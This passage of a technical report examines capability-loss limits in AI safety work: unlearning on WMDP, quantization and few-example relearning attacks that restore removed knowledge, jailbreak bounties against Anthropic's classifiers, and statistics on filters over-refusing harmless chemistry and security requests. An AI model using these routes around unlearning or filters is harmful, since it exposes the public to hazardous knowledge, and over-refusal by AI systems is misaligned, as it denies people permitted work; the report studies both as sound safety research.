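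General benchmarks are also harder to tailor. The researchers who propose an intervention did not write the questions in MMLU or TriviaQA, but they can write their own specialized test and choose its subject. Orgad and colleagues picked a subject where they expected their method to do badly, but other teams might pick one where they expect theirs to do well. Critics may be tempted to search for a bad result, and among hundreds of subjects they will probably find a large loss for almost any intervention.

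This defence does not apply to TriviaQA here, because the researchers tuned the pruning on it. A test that is hard to tailor can also be irrelevant to the behaviour that changed. Public over-refusal sets avoid much of this problem, because they are comparable across studies and closer to the behaviour that safety interventions alter. Researchers could also choose a specialized subject, and decide how much loss they will accept on it, before they see any results.

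Over-refusal needs its own limit because an average over many tests can hide it. If twenty tests have equal weights and equal baseline scores, a model that refuses every prompt in the over-refusal test and is unchanged on the other nineteen still keeps 95 percent of its average score.

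## Removing hazardous knowledge while holding general scores steady

Refusal training can leave dangerous knowledge in a model that a jailbreak may bring out. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) that an unlearned model would be safer even after a successful jailbreak, because the dangerous knowledge would be gone. This is a stronger safety claim than saying that a model rarely gives harmful answers, and it depends on the knowledge being hard to restore.

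### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) describes a later set of 3,668. The questions cover knowledge closely related to the most dangerous facts, because publishing those facts would help attackers. To check that the questions were a fair substitute, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

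The paper also introduces an unlearning method, which it calls CUT. Later papers use a variant called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Both work on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

‖A′(h) − T(h)‖² + α × ‖A′(o) − A(o)‖²

Here h is hazardous text, o is ordinary text, A gives the original model's activations at one layer and A′ gives those of the model in training. The first part pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a target T(h). In CUT, the target is the original activations shifted in a direction that separates prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" from the same prompts with "expert". *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that the target in RMU is a random vector. The second part penalizes any change in the activations for ordinary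 text, and α sets the size of the penalty. Training can still reduce general ability if that lowers the first part enough, so α isn't a tolerance threshold.

Li and colleagues took their hazardous text from biology papers and GitHub documents, and their ordinary text from Wikipedia. They were unsure that the safety benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the loss of general ability, so they did not try it.

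| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

Guessing would score 25 on the first three tests, so both models lost most of their hazardous knowledge. Zephyr kept 97.4 percent of its MMLU score and 98.2 percent of its MT-Bench score. Yi kept 94.7 and 92.9 percent, which would fail a 95 percent retention threshold on both tests. Three earlier unlearning methods did worse on Zephyr. SCRUB, the best of them on MMLU, lowered the MMLU score to 53.7 and still left the biology score at 45.2.

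The overall MMLU score also doesn't show where the losses fell. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and computer science, but its scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the two of MMLU's 57 subjects closest to the hazardous material. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method "unlearns too much". They suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists.

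They also tried to recover the knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's activations, but these did only slightly better than chance. Their automated search for a jailbreak prompt, run on one question from each subject, succeeded against the original Yi models in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned ones after 2,500. Neither test involved further training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that later researchers restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples.

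### How later papers limit the loss

Some later papers do set a numerical limit. In *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) searched over the settings of every method they compared, kept only versions with at least 95 percent of the original model's usefulness, and from these chose the one that had forgotten the most. On WMDP, they measured usefulness by MMLU score. For Zephyr, with a baseline of 58.5, the limit would allow a score as low as 55.6, a loss of nearly 9 percent of the model's above-chance score. Xiao and colleagues say that the rule makes the comparison fair, which was also MLPerf's reason for a quality floor, but they give no source for the 95 percent figure where they introduce it.

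*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) limits how much the model's prediction loss on ordinary text can rise. If the loss rises by more than 0.05, the program stops unlearning and trains only on ordinary text until the loss recovers. If it rises by more than 0.1, the program abandons the run. Perplexity is the exponential of the usual prediction loss, so these limits correspond to perplexity increases of about 5 and 10.5 percent.

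*SEPS* (2025) uses a different baseline, a model trained from the start without the material to be forgotten, and stops unlearning if usefulness falls below that model's. This limit makes sense in principle because the retrained model shows how useful a model can be without the material, but it can be better than the original. On a benchmark that uses the Harry Potter novels, the original scores 66.9 for the knowledge it should keep and the retrained model scores 74.5, so the original would fail the test before unlearning began.

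*LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tuned competing methods to forget as much as possible while keeping performance above "a threshold", but the main text doesn't give the threshold's value. Many other methods set no threshold and use only a penalty, like the second part of the RMU loss.

### What 4-bit quantization restored

A model that has forgotten the chosen material and kept its other scores may not stay that way after compression. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this mainly on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text whose two parts cover BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels.

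They used two basic methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model becomes less likely to produce the text it should forget. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as a rejected answer in preference training. Each method used alone destroyed the model's usefulness. Researchers therefore add a penalty computed on text the model should still know, which Zhang and colleagues call a utility constraint. One version continues ordinary training on that text ("retain training" in the table), and the other keeps the model's predictions close to the original's ("prediction matching").

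Each cell below gives the score on the news articles at full precision, then at 4 bits. The scores measure word overlap with the correct text.

| Model | Reciting removed articles | Questions on removed articles | Questions on other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4, 34.2 | 63.9, 54.4 | 55.2, 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8, 18.5 | 33.1, 36.0 | 55.0, 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0, 25.0 | 28.9, 50.1 | 34.2, 47.7 |
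| Gradient ascent, prediction matching | 14.1, 33.8 | 27.1, 50.9 | 23.1, 45.8 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.3, 33.2 | 46.1, 51.4 | 38.6, 48.2 |
| NPO, prediction matching | 16.6, 34.1 | 36.6, 53.7 | 33.3, 48.8 |

At 4 bits, three of the four unlearned models reproduced the removed articles almost as well as the original model did when quantized to 4 bits. Across both datasets, models with a utility constraint retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget when run at full precision, and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits barely changed the scores. Two more sophisticated 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, restored about as much knowledge as simple rounding did.

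The size of the recovery depends on the baseline. A later paper, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), reports that retained knowledge on the news articles rose from 13 to 54 percent. Those figures match the average recitation scores in the table divided by the full-precision original's 58.4. Dividing the 4-bit average by the 4-bit original's 34.2 gives 92 percent. The 54 percent figure is a better guide to how much text leaks, while the 92 percent figure shows how little of the unlearning survived.

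Quantization also restored ordinary knowledge. The second gradient ascent model scored 23.1 on the other articles at full precision and 45.8 at 4 bits. An engineer checking the compressed model against a rule requiring 99 percent retention would find 198 percent, and might not suspect that the model had also recovered knowledge of the removed articles.

### Why rounding undoes a small change

Simple quantization divides the range of the weights into equal steps. If the largest weight in a block has size m and each weight gets N bits, the step is

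Δ = m ÷ 2^(N−1).

Quantization rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of Δ. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which m is 200. At 4 bits, Δ is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. At 8 bits, Δ is about 1.56, so only weights between about −0.78 and 0.78 become zero.

Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 4. At 4 bits, both values round to 0, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, 3 rounds to 3.125 and 4 rounds to 4.6875, so the two models still differ.

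A small change can survive rounding if the weight lies near a boundary. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of size d carries a share d ÷ Δ of them across, where Δ is the distance between boundaries. A change of 1 would alter 4 percent of the weights at 4 bits and 64 percent at 8 bits. At 4 bits, each weight that crosses moves by 25 instead of 1, and the other 96 percent return to the values they have in the quantized original.

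Unlearning usually makes small changes to the model because researchers want to protect its other abilities. They train in small steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.00001 in the MUSE experiments, compared with 0.0003 when Meta trained Llama-3-8B. The utility constraint also discourages changes that would affect ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights change. Their measurements suggest that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow range of weights where it has forgotten the text, surrounded by weights where it still remembers it. Ordinary abilities persist over a much broader range, so any disturbance of the right size could undo the forgetting and do little other harm. The two explanations are compatible, but the scores on the other articles favour the rounding account. They rose from between 23 and 39 to between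 46 and 49, close to the 4-bit original's 48.2, and a random disturbance would be unlikely to improve them so consistently.

### How a strict limit can weaken the safety claim

A strict limit on capability loss favors small changes to the weights, which are the most likely to be erased by rounding. Two unlearned models could therefore have the same WMDP score at full precision, yet the hazardous knowledge could be easier to restore in the one that kept more of its general capability. This is worse than the problem with backdoor pruning, where passing an accuracy limit merely gave no evidence that the backdoor was gone.

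The experiment supports this argument only indirectly, because its models did not meet a strict limit. On the news articles, they kept 42 to 70 percent of the original model's score for knowledge they were supposed to retain. A model trained with NPO and no utility constraint also recovered some of the removed text when quantized to 4 bits, and its recitation score rose from 0 to 16.2. The constraint therefore isn't the only cause, and small training steps probably contributed. News articles and novels also differ from hazardous biology, which overlaps more with legitimate science.

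The risk depends on who controls the weights. A company that hosts its own model can test the model at the precision it uses. If it publishes the weights, anyone can quantize them, and many users do so just to fit the model on their computers. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls quantization one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it requires no special prompts or further training on the removed text. A safety claim about a published model therefore needs to cover its quantized copies.

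### Larger changes to fewer weights

One approach is to make changes too large for rounding to erase, but only in part of the network. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a method called SURE, which trains only the components with the most influence on the text to be forgotten, at a learning rate 5 to 20 times higher than in the MUSE experiments. On the Harry Potter novels, SURE lowered the 4-bit recitation score of the gradient ascent model with prediction matching from 75.6 to 16.4. The model's score for related knowledge that it should have kept also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

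The side effects varied greatly between tests. With SURE, the full-precision gradient ascent model with retain training improved from 22.8 to 29.2 on MMLU but fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on a test of truthfulness and from 6.7 to 0 on TriviaQA. MMLU was a poor check for this model because the original scored only 28.7, barely above chance.

Shen and colleagues' method, LUNAR, first records the model's average activations for prompts it already declines to answer, such as harmful requests or questions about imaginary countries. It then retrains one weight matrix, in a single layer or a few layers, so that questions about the removed material produce similar activations and the model responds that it cannot answer. Another term in the loss penalizes changes to the activations for other questions.

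LUNAR's effect mostly survived 4-bit quantization because the method makes large changes to a small number of weights. On questions about invented contracts, word overlap with the removed answers rose from 0.007 to 0.167 for Llama2-7B, stayed at 0.060 for Gemma-7B and fell from 0.012 to zero for Qwen2-7B. The effect also survived attempts to skip the altered layers or subtract the added direction. But LUNAR relies on the model's ability to decline to answer, so these results don't establish that the knowledge is gone. The four attacks in the paper also don't include retraining.

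Other papers confine the change in different ways. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. On the Harry Potter novels, this raised the 4-bit score for retained knowledge from 50.17 to 58.10 for NPO with retain training, the largest gain in the paper. A different model, which used gradient ascent with prediction matching, recalled almost none of the removed text at 4 bits. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) edits selected layers and measures the share of edited weights whose 4-bit values change. Researchers could report this share alongside a retention score as a direct measure of how much of the edit survives, although a weight can change without removing any knowledge.

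These results weaken the case that the conflict is unavoidable. A tolerance threshold limits changes in a model's behaviour, and a large change to a few weights can in principle leave behaviour on ordinary text the same. The danger comes from meeting the threshold by making tiny changes to weights throughout the model.

### Training for robustness to quantization

Wang and colleagues instead simulate quantization during unlearning. They estimate each weight's sensitivity for forgetting, divide it by the weight's sensitivity for ordinary text, and select the weights with the highest ratios. During training, they replace the rows containing these weights with rounded versions, so that training has to reach a solution that still works after rounding. They also update only the layers that matter much more for forgetting than for ordinary text.

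The table compares this method with SURE on the news articles, with every model at 4 bits.

| Model | Reciting removed articles | Questions on removed articles | Questions on other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction matching | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| With SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| With simulated rounding | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
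| NPO, retain training | 33.2 | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| With SURE | 21.1 | 35.9 | 32.0 |
| With simulated rounding | 21.8 | 34.3 | 37.2 |

Both remedies brought the model close to one that had never seen the removed articles, which is all the forgetting required. Simulated rounding also preserved more of the other knowledge, but it kept only 81 and 77 percent of the 4-bit original's score in these two cases. Neither model would meet even a 90 percent limit on this test.

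### Relearning from a few examples

An attacker with the weights can also train the model on some of the removed material and see whether the rest comes back. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested this on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP biology questions. After unlearning with NPO, the model's accuracy was about 26 percent, close to chance. Fine-tuning on 60 examples raised it to 63 percent, nearly the 65.5 percent that Li and colleagues had measured before unlearning. With added protection against relearning, accuracy after the same attack was only 36 percent.

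In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14 unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 questions it was supposed to have forgotten, then tested it on others. Every method was vulnerable to this, including seven variants of NPO designed to be more robust.

Their explanation again involves protecting ordinary abilities. For each forgotten answer, they measured the gap in log-probability between the correct word and its strongest competitor. A model that has never seen the authors has a strongly negative gap. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, unlearning stopped before the gap fell that far. Many methods stop driving forgetting once the right answer becomes unlikely, while training on retained questions, which share much of their wording with the forgotten ones, continues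 to counteract it. Models with larger remaining gaps also tended to relearn more.

Yin and colleagues' remedy, margin calibration, is a short round of further training that continues to reduce the gap. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions steady on Alpaca, the collection of everyday requests. For the 1B models, margin calibration cut the average word overlap after the 20-example attack from 0.41 to 0.18.

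### Tight limits and resistance to relearning

Before this hardening, the 14 methods kept MMLU accuracy within 0.02 of the original model's at every size, except for one NPO variant at 8B. Afterwards, three of the 1B models scored between 0.256 and 0.287, where random guessing would score 0.25. The table applies two common limits to the paper's MMLU scores, comparing each method with the model before unlearning.

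| Model size | Original accuracy | Methods meeting 99% before hardening | After | Methods meeting 95% before hardening | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.480 | 8 of 14 | 0 | 14 of 14 | 2 |
| 3B | 0.616 | 12 of 14 | 6 | 14 of 14 | 11 |
| 8B | 0.670 | 10 of 14 | 1 | 13 of 14 | 11 |

Larger models usually kept more of their general scores. One exception was the method JensUn, which left the 1B model with 93 percent of its MMLU score but reduced the 8B model's score to 0.235, below chance.

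After hardening, only a version of NPO trained with random noise in its activations met the 99 percent limit at 8B. It kept 99.1 percent of the original model's MMLU accuracy, and hardening also made its unlearning harder to reverse, as measured by relearning.

The result is less favourable on TOFU's own measure of usefulness, which combines nine scores, including performance on questions about authors the model should still know. Hardening cut the 1B models' average from 0.27 to 0.11, so they retained about 41 percent of it. One of the two 1B models that still met a 95 percent limit on MMLU scored 0.127 on this measure. The 0.27 baseline is uncertain, since the official evaluation program gave the same unhardened models an average of 0.44.

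The resistance also has limits. With 100 examples instead of 20, the hardened 1B models' average word overlap rose from 0.18 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 for the unhardened ones. RMU changed most, from 0.029 to 0.320. Yin and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far an attack of a given size can raise the gap, but it was too loose to guarantee safety for the three models they checked.

Results on hazardous knowledge are somewhat more encouraging. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) concentrates unlearning on the less prominent patterns in a model's activations. When applied to RMU and another unlearning method, this reduced how much knowledge a relearning attack recovered on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, though the attack still recovered some. MMLU scores were comparable to or better than those without the change.

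An MMLU limit is also easier to meet on TOFU than on WMDP. MMLU has no questions about TOFU's invented authors, so a method could erase all knowledge of them without lowering the score. Hazardous biology overlaps with virology, where Li and colleagues' method did much of its damage. A fair test of a method that resists relearning would need a separate limit for neighbouring subjects such as virology, measured at the precision people will use.

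## Filters on deployed chatbots, with limits measured on real traffic

Pruning and unlearning change a model's weights, so researchers look for capability loss by testing the altered model. A filter that screens requests and answers doesn't change the weights, so the model tested without it would score exactly as before on MMLU or TriviaQA. Its retention would be 100 percent no matter how much the filter degraded the service. The filter's drawbacks are blocked harmless requests, delay and extra computing. A company can count the harmless requests it blocks in its own traffic and limit them directly.

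### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, for example, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model writes sample conversations on each subject, and the researchers train the filters on them.

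One classifier reads the user's input. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a cut-off, the system stops the answer. The delay is short because users don't have to wait for a check of the whole answer.

The increase in computation is larger. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average input was 19,323 tokens and the average output only 607, so nearly all the extra computation comes from processing the input a second time.

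The cut-off determines how the filter errs. A lower one catches more dangerous exchanges and also blocks more harmless ones.

### The 2025 results

The paper covers three versions of the filter.

| Version | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | Test of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% | Attacks by people, over 3,000 hours |
| Improved version | About 1.74% | A sample of the prompts people had used against the prototype |
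| Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without the filter | Automated attacks |

The researchers prioritized protection in the prototype, which led to a refusal rate they call impractically high. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and about 183 people actively participated. None of the 113 reports participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safety training would give. Some reports did contain harmful information from the model, and nine had more than six answers at that level of detail.

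On a random tenth of this contest's prompts, attacks succeeded about 14 percent of the time against a model with ordinary safety training and 0.5 percent after the researchers added both classifiers. The improved version did even better, with a refusal rate the researchers call acceptable. But the participants had written those prompts to defeat the prototype, and might have found others that worked against the improved version.

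The chemical weapons filter blocked over 95 percent of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, while the model alone blocked 14 percent. The filter added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. The 0.38-point rise in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations with free and Pro users of Claude.ai, so it represents only 19 conversations, and the true rise could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.55 points.

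The paper's abstract reports both thousands of hours of human testing and a 0.38-point increase in refusals, but these results come from different filters. The human testers attacked a filter that refused almost half of all traffic, and refusing that much makes it much easier to be safe. The evidence for the other filter's protection comes from an automated test on ten questions about chemical weapons.

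### Who set the limit

Sharma and colleagues did fix limits before choosing the cut-offs for the chemical weapons filter. They tried many pairs of cut-offs, one for each classifier, and took the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding any of these limits:

- 0.5 points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT
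- 5 percent of single requests from WildChat
- 5 points of extra refusals on the over-refusal set OR-Bench

The researchers neither derive the three figures nor cite a compression rule for them. None of the figures applies to Claude.ai traffic, where the researchers measured refusals afterwards and then judged the result. Anthropic's staff therefore chose both the limits and the meaning of "acceptable", although its users bear the consequences.

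The procedure is still sounder than the rules for pruning backdoors, because Sharma and colleagues could measure protection as well as false alarms, and they maximized protection within the limit on false alarms. Holding false alarms constant also let them see which changes to the filter helped. For instance, training on the list of permitted subjects improved protection by over 40 percent.

### The 2026 successor

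Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced computation by giving most traffic only a light check. Their final system begins with a probe, a weighted sum of activations that the model already computes. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier. It can tolerate many false alarms because a false alarm at this stage triggers a second check rather than a refusal. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, points out the drawback that the stronger classifier checks only the exchanges flagged by the first screen.

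The table compares the final system with three others that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it obtained more than five of eight forbidden answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
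| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month of "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025, in which the filter classified real traffic but blocked nothing. Cunningham and colleagues' own figure for the older design is 0.073 percent, so the like-for-like fall is about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. They also compare the new rate with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement, but that figure covered a different subject and counted conversations rather than individual queries.

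The compute saving is much clearer. If the older design added about 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model, 3.5 percent of that addition is about 0.8 percent, close to the estimate of roughly 1 percent that *Exstill* attributes to Anthropic.

This time people attacked the same system whose refusals the company had measured. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, and no attack obtained all eight answers at half the detail. That is too few weaknesses to rank this system against the older design with confidence. Attackers found 13 in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and if the two were equally strong, there would still be about a 15 percent chance of finding one or none of the 14 in the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme also broke the two-classifier system, which no participant had fully managed, so a clean result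 from paid volunteers is limited reassurance.

For the first two systems in the table, the researchers set the cut-offs in advance to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat traffic, and calibrated the stronger classifier in the third system the same way. They again give no reason for the figure. For the final system, they report the measured rate and mention "stringent" requirements for deployment but don't state a maximum.

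### A million harmless requests a day

Small percentages are easier to judge as counts, so the table converts each reported rate into the number of requests refused per day out of a million harmless ones. It treats every refusal in the reported rates as a mistake, which overstates the harm because some of those requests were probably dangerous.

| Filter | Rate | Harmless requests blocked each day |
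|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 44% | 440,000 |
| 2025 improved version | 1.74% | 17,400 |
| 2025 chemical weapons filter | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Older design, as measured in 2026 | 0.073% | 730 |
| 2026 final system | 0.05% | 500 |

Mistakenly blocking 500 of a million daily requests would be a minor nuisance if the blocks fell at random, but a larger problem if they fell mostly on one group. Suppose biology students send 1 percent of the requests, or 10,000 a day, and receive 80 percent of the mistaken blocks. The final system would block 400 of their requests, or 4 percent, and only about 0.01 percent of everyone else's. A student who sends 20 requests a day would have a 56 percent chance of at least one block, compared with 1 percent if the blocks were spread evenly. At the 2025 mistaken-block rate of 0.38 percent of all requests, the students would lose 30 percent of theirs.

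A group's rate of mistaken blocks is the overall rate multiplied by the group's share of the mistakes and divided by its share of the requests, so small groups can fare worst. If a filter for hacking had the same overall rate, and security workers sent 0.2 percent of the requests but received 80 percent of the mistaken blocks, they would lose a fifth of their requests.

The shares in these examples are invented, but Sharma and colleagues found a real imbalance for chemistry.

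| Harmless material | Blocked by the chemical weapons filter |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

People chatting about chemistry met extra refusals at about nine times the rate of Claude.ai users in general. The model alone already refused 3.6 percent of those chemistry conversations, and the filter raised that to 7 percent. The gap between MMLU and GPQA matters more, because GPQA's graduate-level questions are mostly harder, so the burden seems to grow with expertise. If blocks on the GPQA chemistry questions counted as wrong answers, retention would be about 74 percent with no change in the model's underlying ability, assuming the blocked questions were no harder than the rest.

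Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate to the classifiers' limited grasp of chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. They expect the problem to shrink as models improve. It may, but a lower overall rate doesn't guarantee that it will. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but give no refusal rate for scientists using the final system.

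### Weaker answers instead of refusals

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began having a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned these safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly. They sometimes caught harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with 0.05 percent of queries, because one session can contain many requests and the safeguards also covered cybersecurity.

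A weaker answer annoys users less than a refusal but is harder to notice. Fable 5 returned in July after US export controls had interrupted its release. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted the controls in over 99 percent of cases. Users complained that the model had become less capable. The software blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that outside testers found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

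Testing the whole system shows this loss as a lower benchmark score. Anthropic sells the same model under the name Mythos with some safeguards lifted, and in September published results for both versions. By paddo's account, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to security. On a 100-point scale, a 5.1-point loss is more than 5 percent of any baseline score, so it fails a 95 percent retention threshold.

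The two versions also let Anthropic relieve the groups its filters burden most. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos. Li and colleagues had suggested a similar arrangement for virologists who needed a model that hadn't been through unlearning. Anthropic's arrangement helps a hospital laboratory or a security company, but probably not a biology student working alone.

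### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the development of the most capable models. He also described steps the company had already taken, including pausing the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

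Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports the pause. Johnson's article does not distinguish the pause from a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes them and notes that the existing models stayed on sale. The release pause depends on the state of the classifiers and has no stated end date.

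In the quoted passage, Amodei ties the standard for classifiers to more capable models. This suggests that the main worry was misuse the filters would miss, since a missed request does more damage with such a model. He doesn't mention wrongful blocking there or give a figure for the standard. A "standard" could still include a limit on false alarms, and in June the company had said it was working to reduce them.

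Wrongful blocking may still have mattered indirectly. Anthropic could have caught more misuse with its existing classifiers by lowering their cut-offs, as it did with the prototype that refused 44 percent of traffic. It held the models back instead, which suggests that lower cut-offs would either have given too little protection or have blocked more harmless requests than the company would accept.

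## Testing a loss against a threshold, and deriving the threshold from costs

Most of the limits described so far, from 4 percent of a classifier's accuracy to 0.1 percent of chat traffic, were given without a reason. Researchers also tended to compare them with the measured loss alone, although a different set of test questions would have given a somewhat different loss. A non-inferiority test accounts for that uncertainty. The choice of limit is separate and depends on how much harm the intervention prevents.

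### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the altered model is as good as the baseline. Researchers reject that assumption only if the measured loss would be unlikely if it were true, which is hard to show with few questions.

Suppose a model loses 4 points on a test of 100 questions, and 8 percent of its answers flip between right and wrong. The standard error of the loss is about 2.8 points, so the loss is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. But a true loss of 8 points would fit the data as well as no loss.

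A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers assume that the altered model is worse by at least a chosen margin, and need enough evidence to reject that assumption. They calculate an upper bound on the true loss and check that it lies below the margin. A small test makes it harder for the model to pass, because greater uncertainty raises the bound. In this example the bound is about 8.7 points, so the model would fail at a margin of 5.

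### How drug regulators justify a margin

Drug companies use non-inferiority tests when an effective treatment already exists and it would be unethical to give patients a placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to choose the margin before the trial. The company first estimates the whole effect of the existing drug from earlier trials against a placebo. The margin can't be larger than that, because a new drug that lost the whole effect would work no better than a placebo. Clinical judgment then determines how much of the effect patients could acceptably lose, which usually gives a smaller margin.

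For example, earlier trials showed that streptokinase, which dissolves blood clots, reduced the death rate after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, or by at least 2.1 after allowing for chance. FDA required a newer drug, reteplase, to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so its trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and FDA approved the drug.

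The figure of one half would be a poor guide for language models, because a model that lost half of its above-chance score would be far less useful. But the order of the steps does carry over: estimating what is at stake, deciding how much of it people can accept losing, and only then collecting the data.

The FDA also accepts a larger margin if the new drug has an important advantage, such as better safety. AI safety researchers do something similar when they accept a less capable model because it is safer. But the guidance gives no formula for how much larger the margin can be, and it doesn't cover trials that evaluate a drug's safety.

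The guidance also warns that a careless trial can make an inferior drug look non-inferior. For instance, if patients in both groups skip their pills, the difference between the drugs shrinks. A trial must therefore be able to detect a difference if one exists. Many tests of helpfulness lack this ability. Even a large, precise multiple-choice test may not detect over-refusal.

Few AI researchers declare a margin in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none declared a margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a measured result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software wrapped around a model affects its safety scores, is an exception. It uses a margin of 2 points, which its researchers consider the smallest difference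 that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Only 4 of its 12 comparisons met that margin.

### A paired test for degraded language models

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) propose a test for quantized and otherwise optimized models that uses only the answers that flip between right and wrong. If the original and optimized models are equally accurate, a flip is equally likely to go in either direction. Suppose b answers go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right. The researchers calculate the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would produce at least b heads, and conclude that the model has degraded if that probability is low enough, for example below 5 percent.

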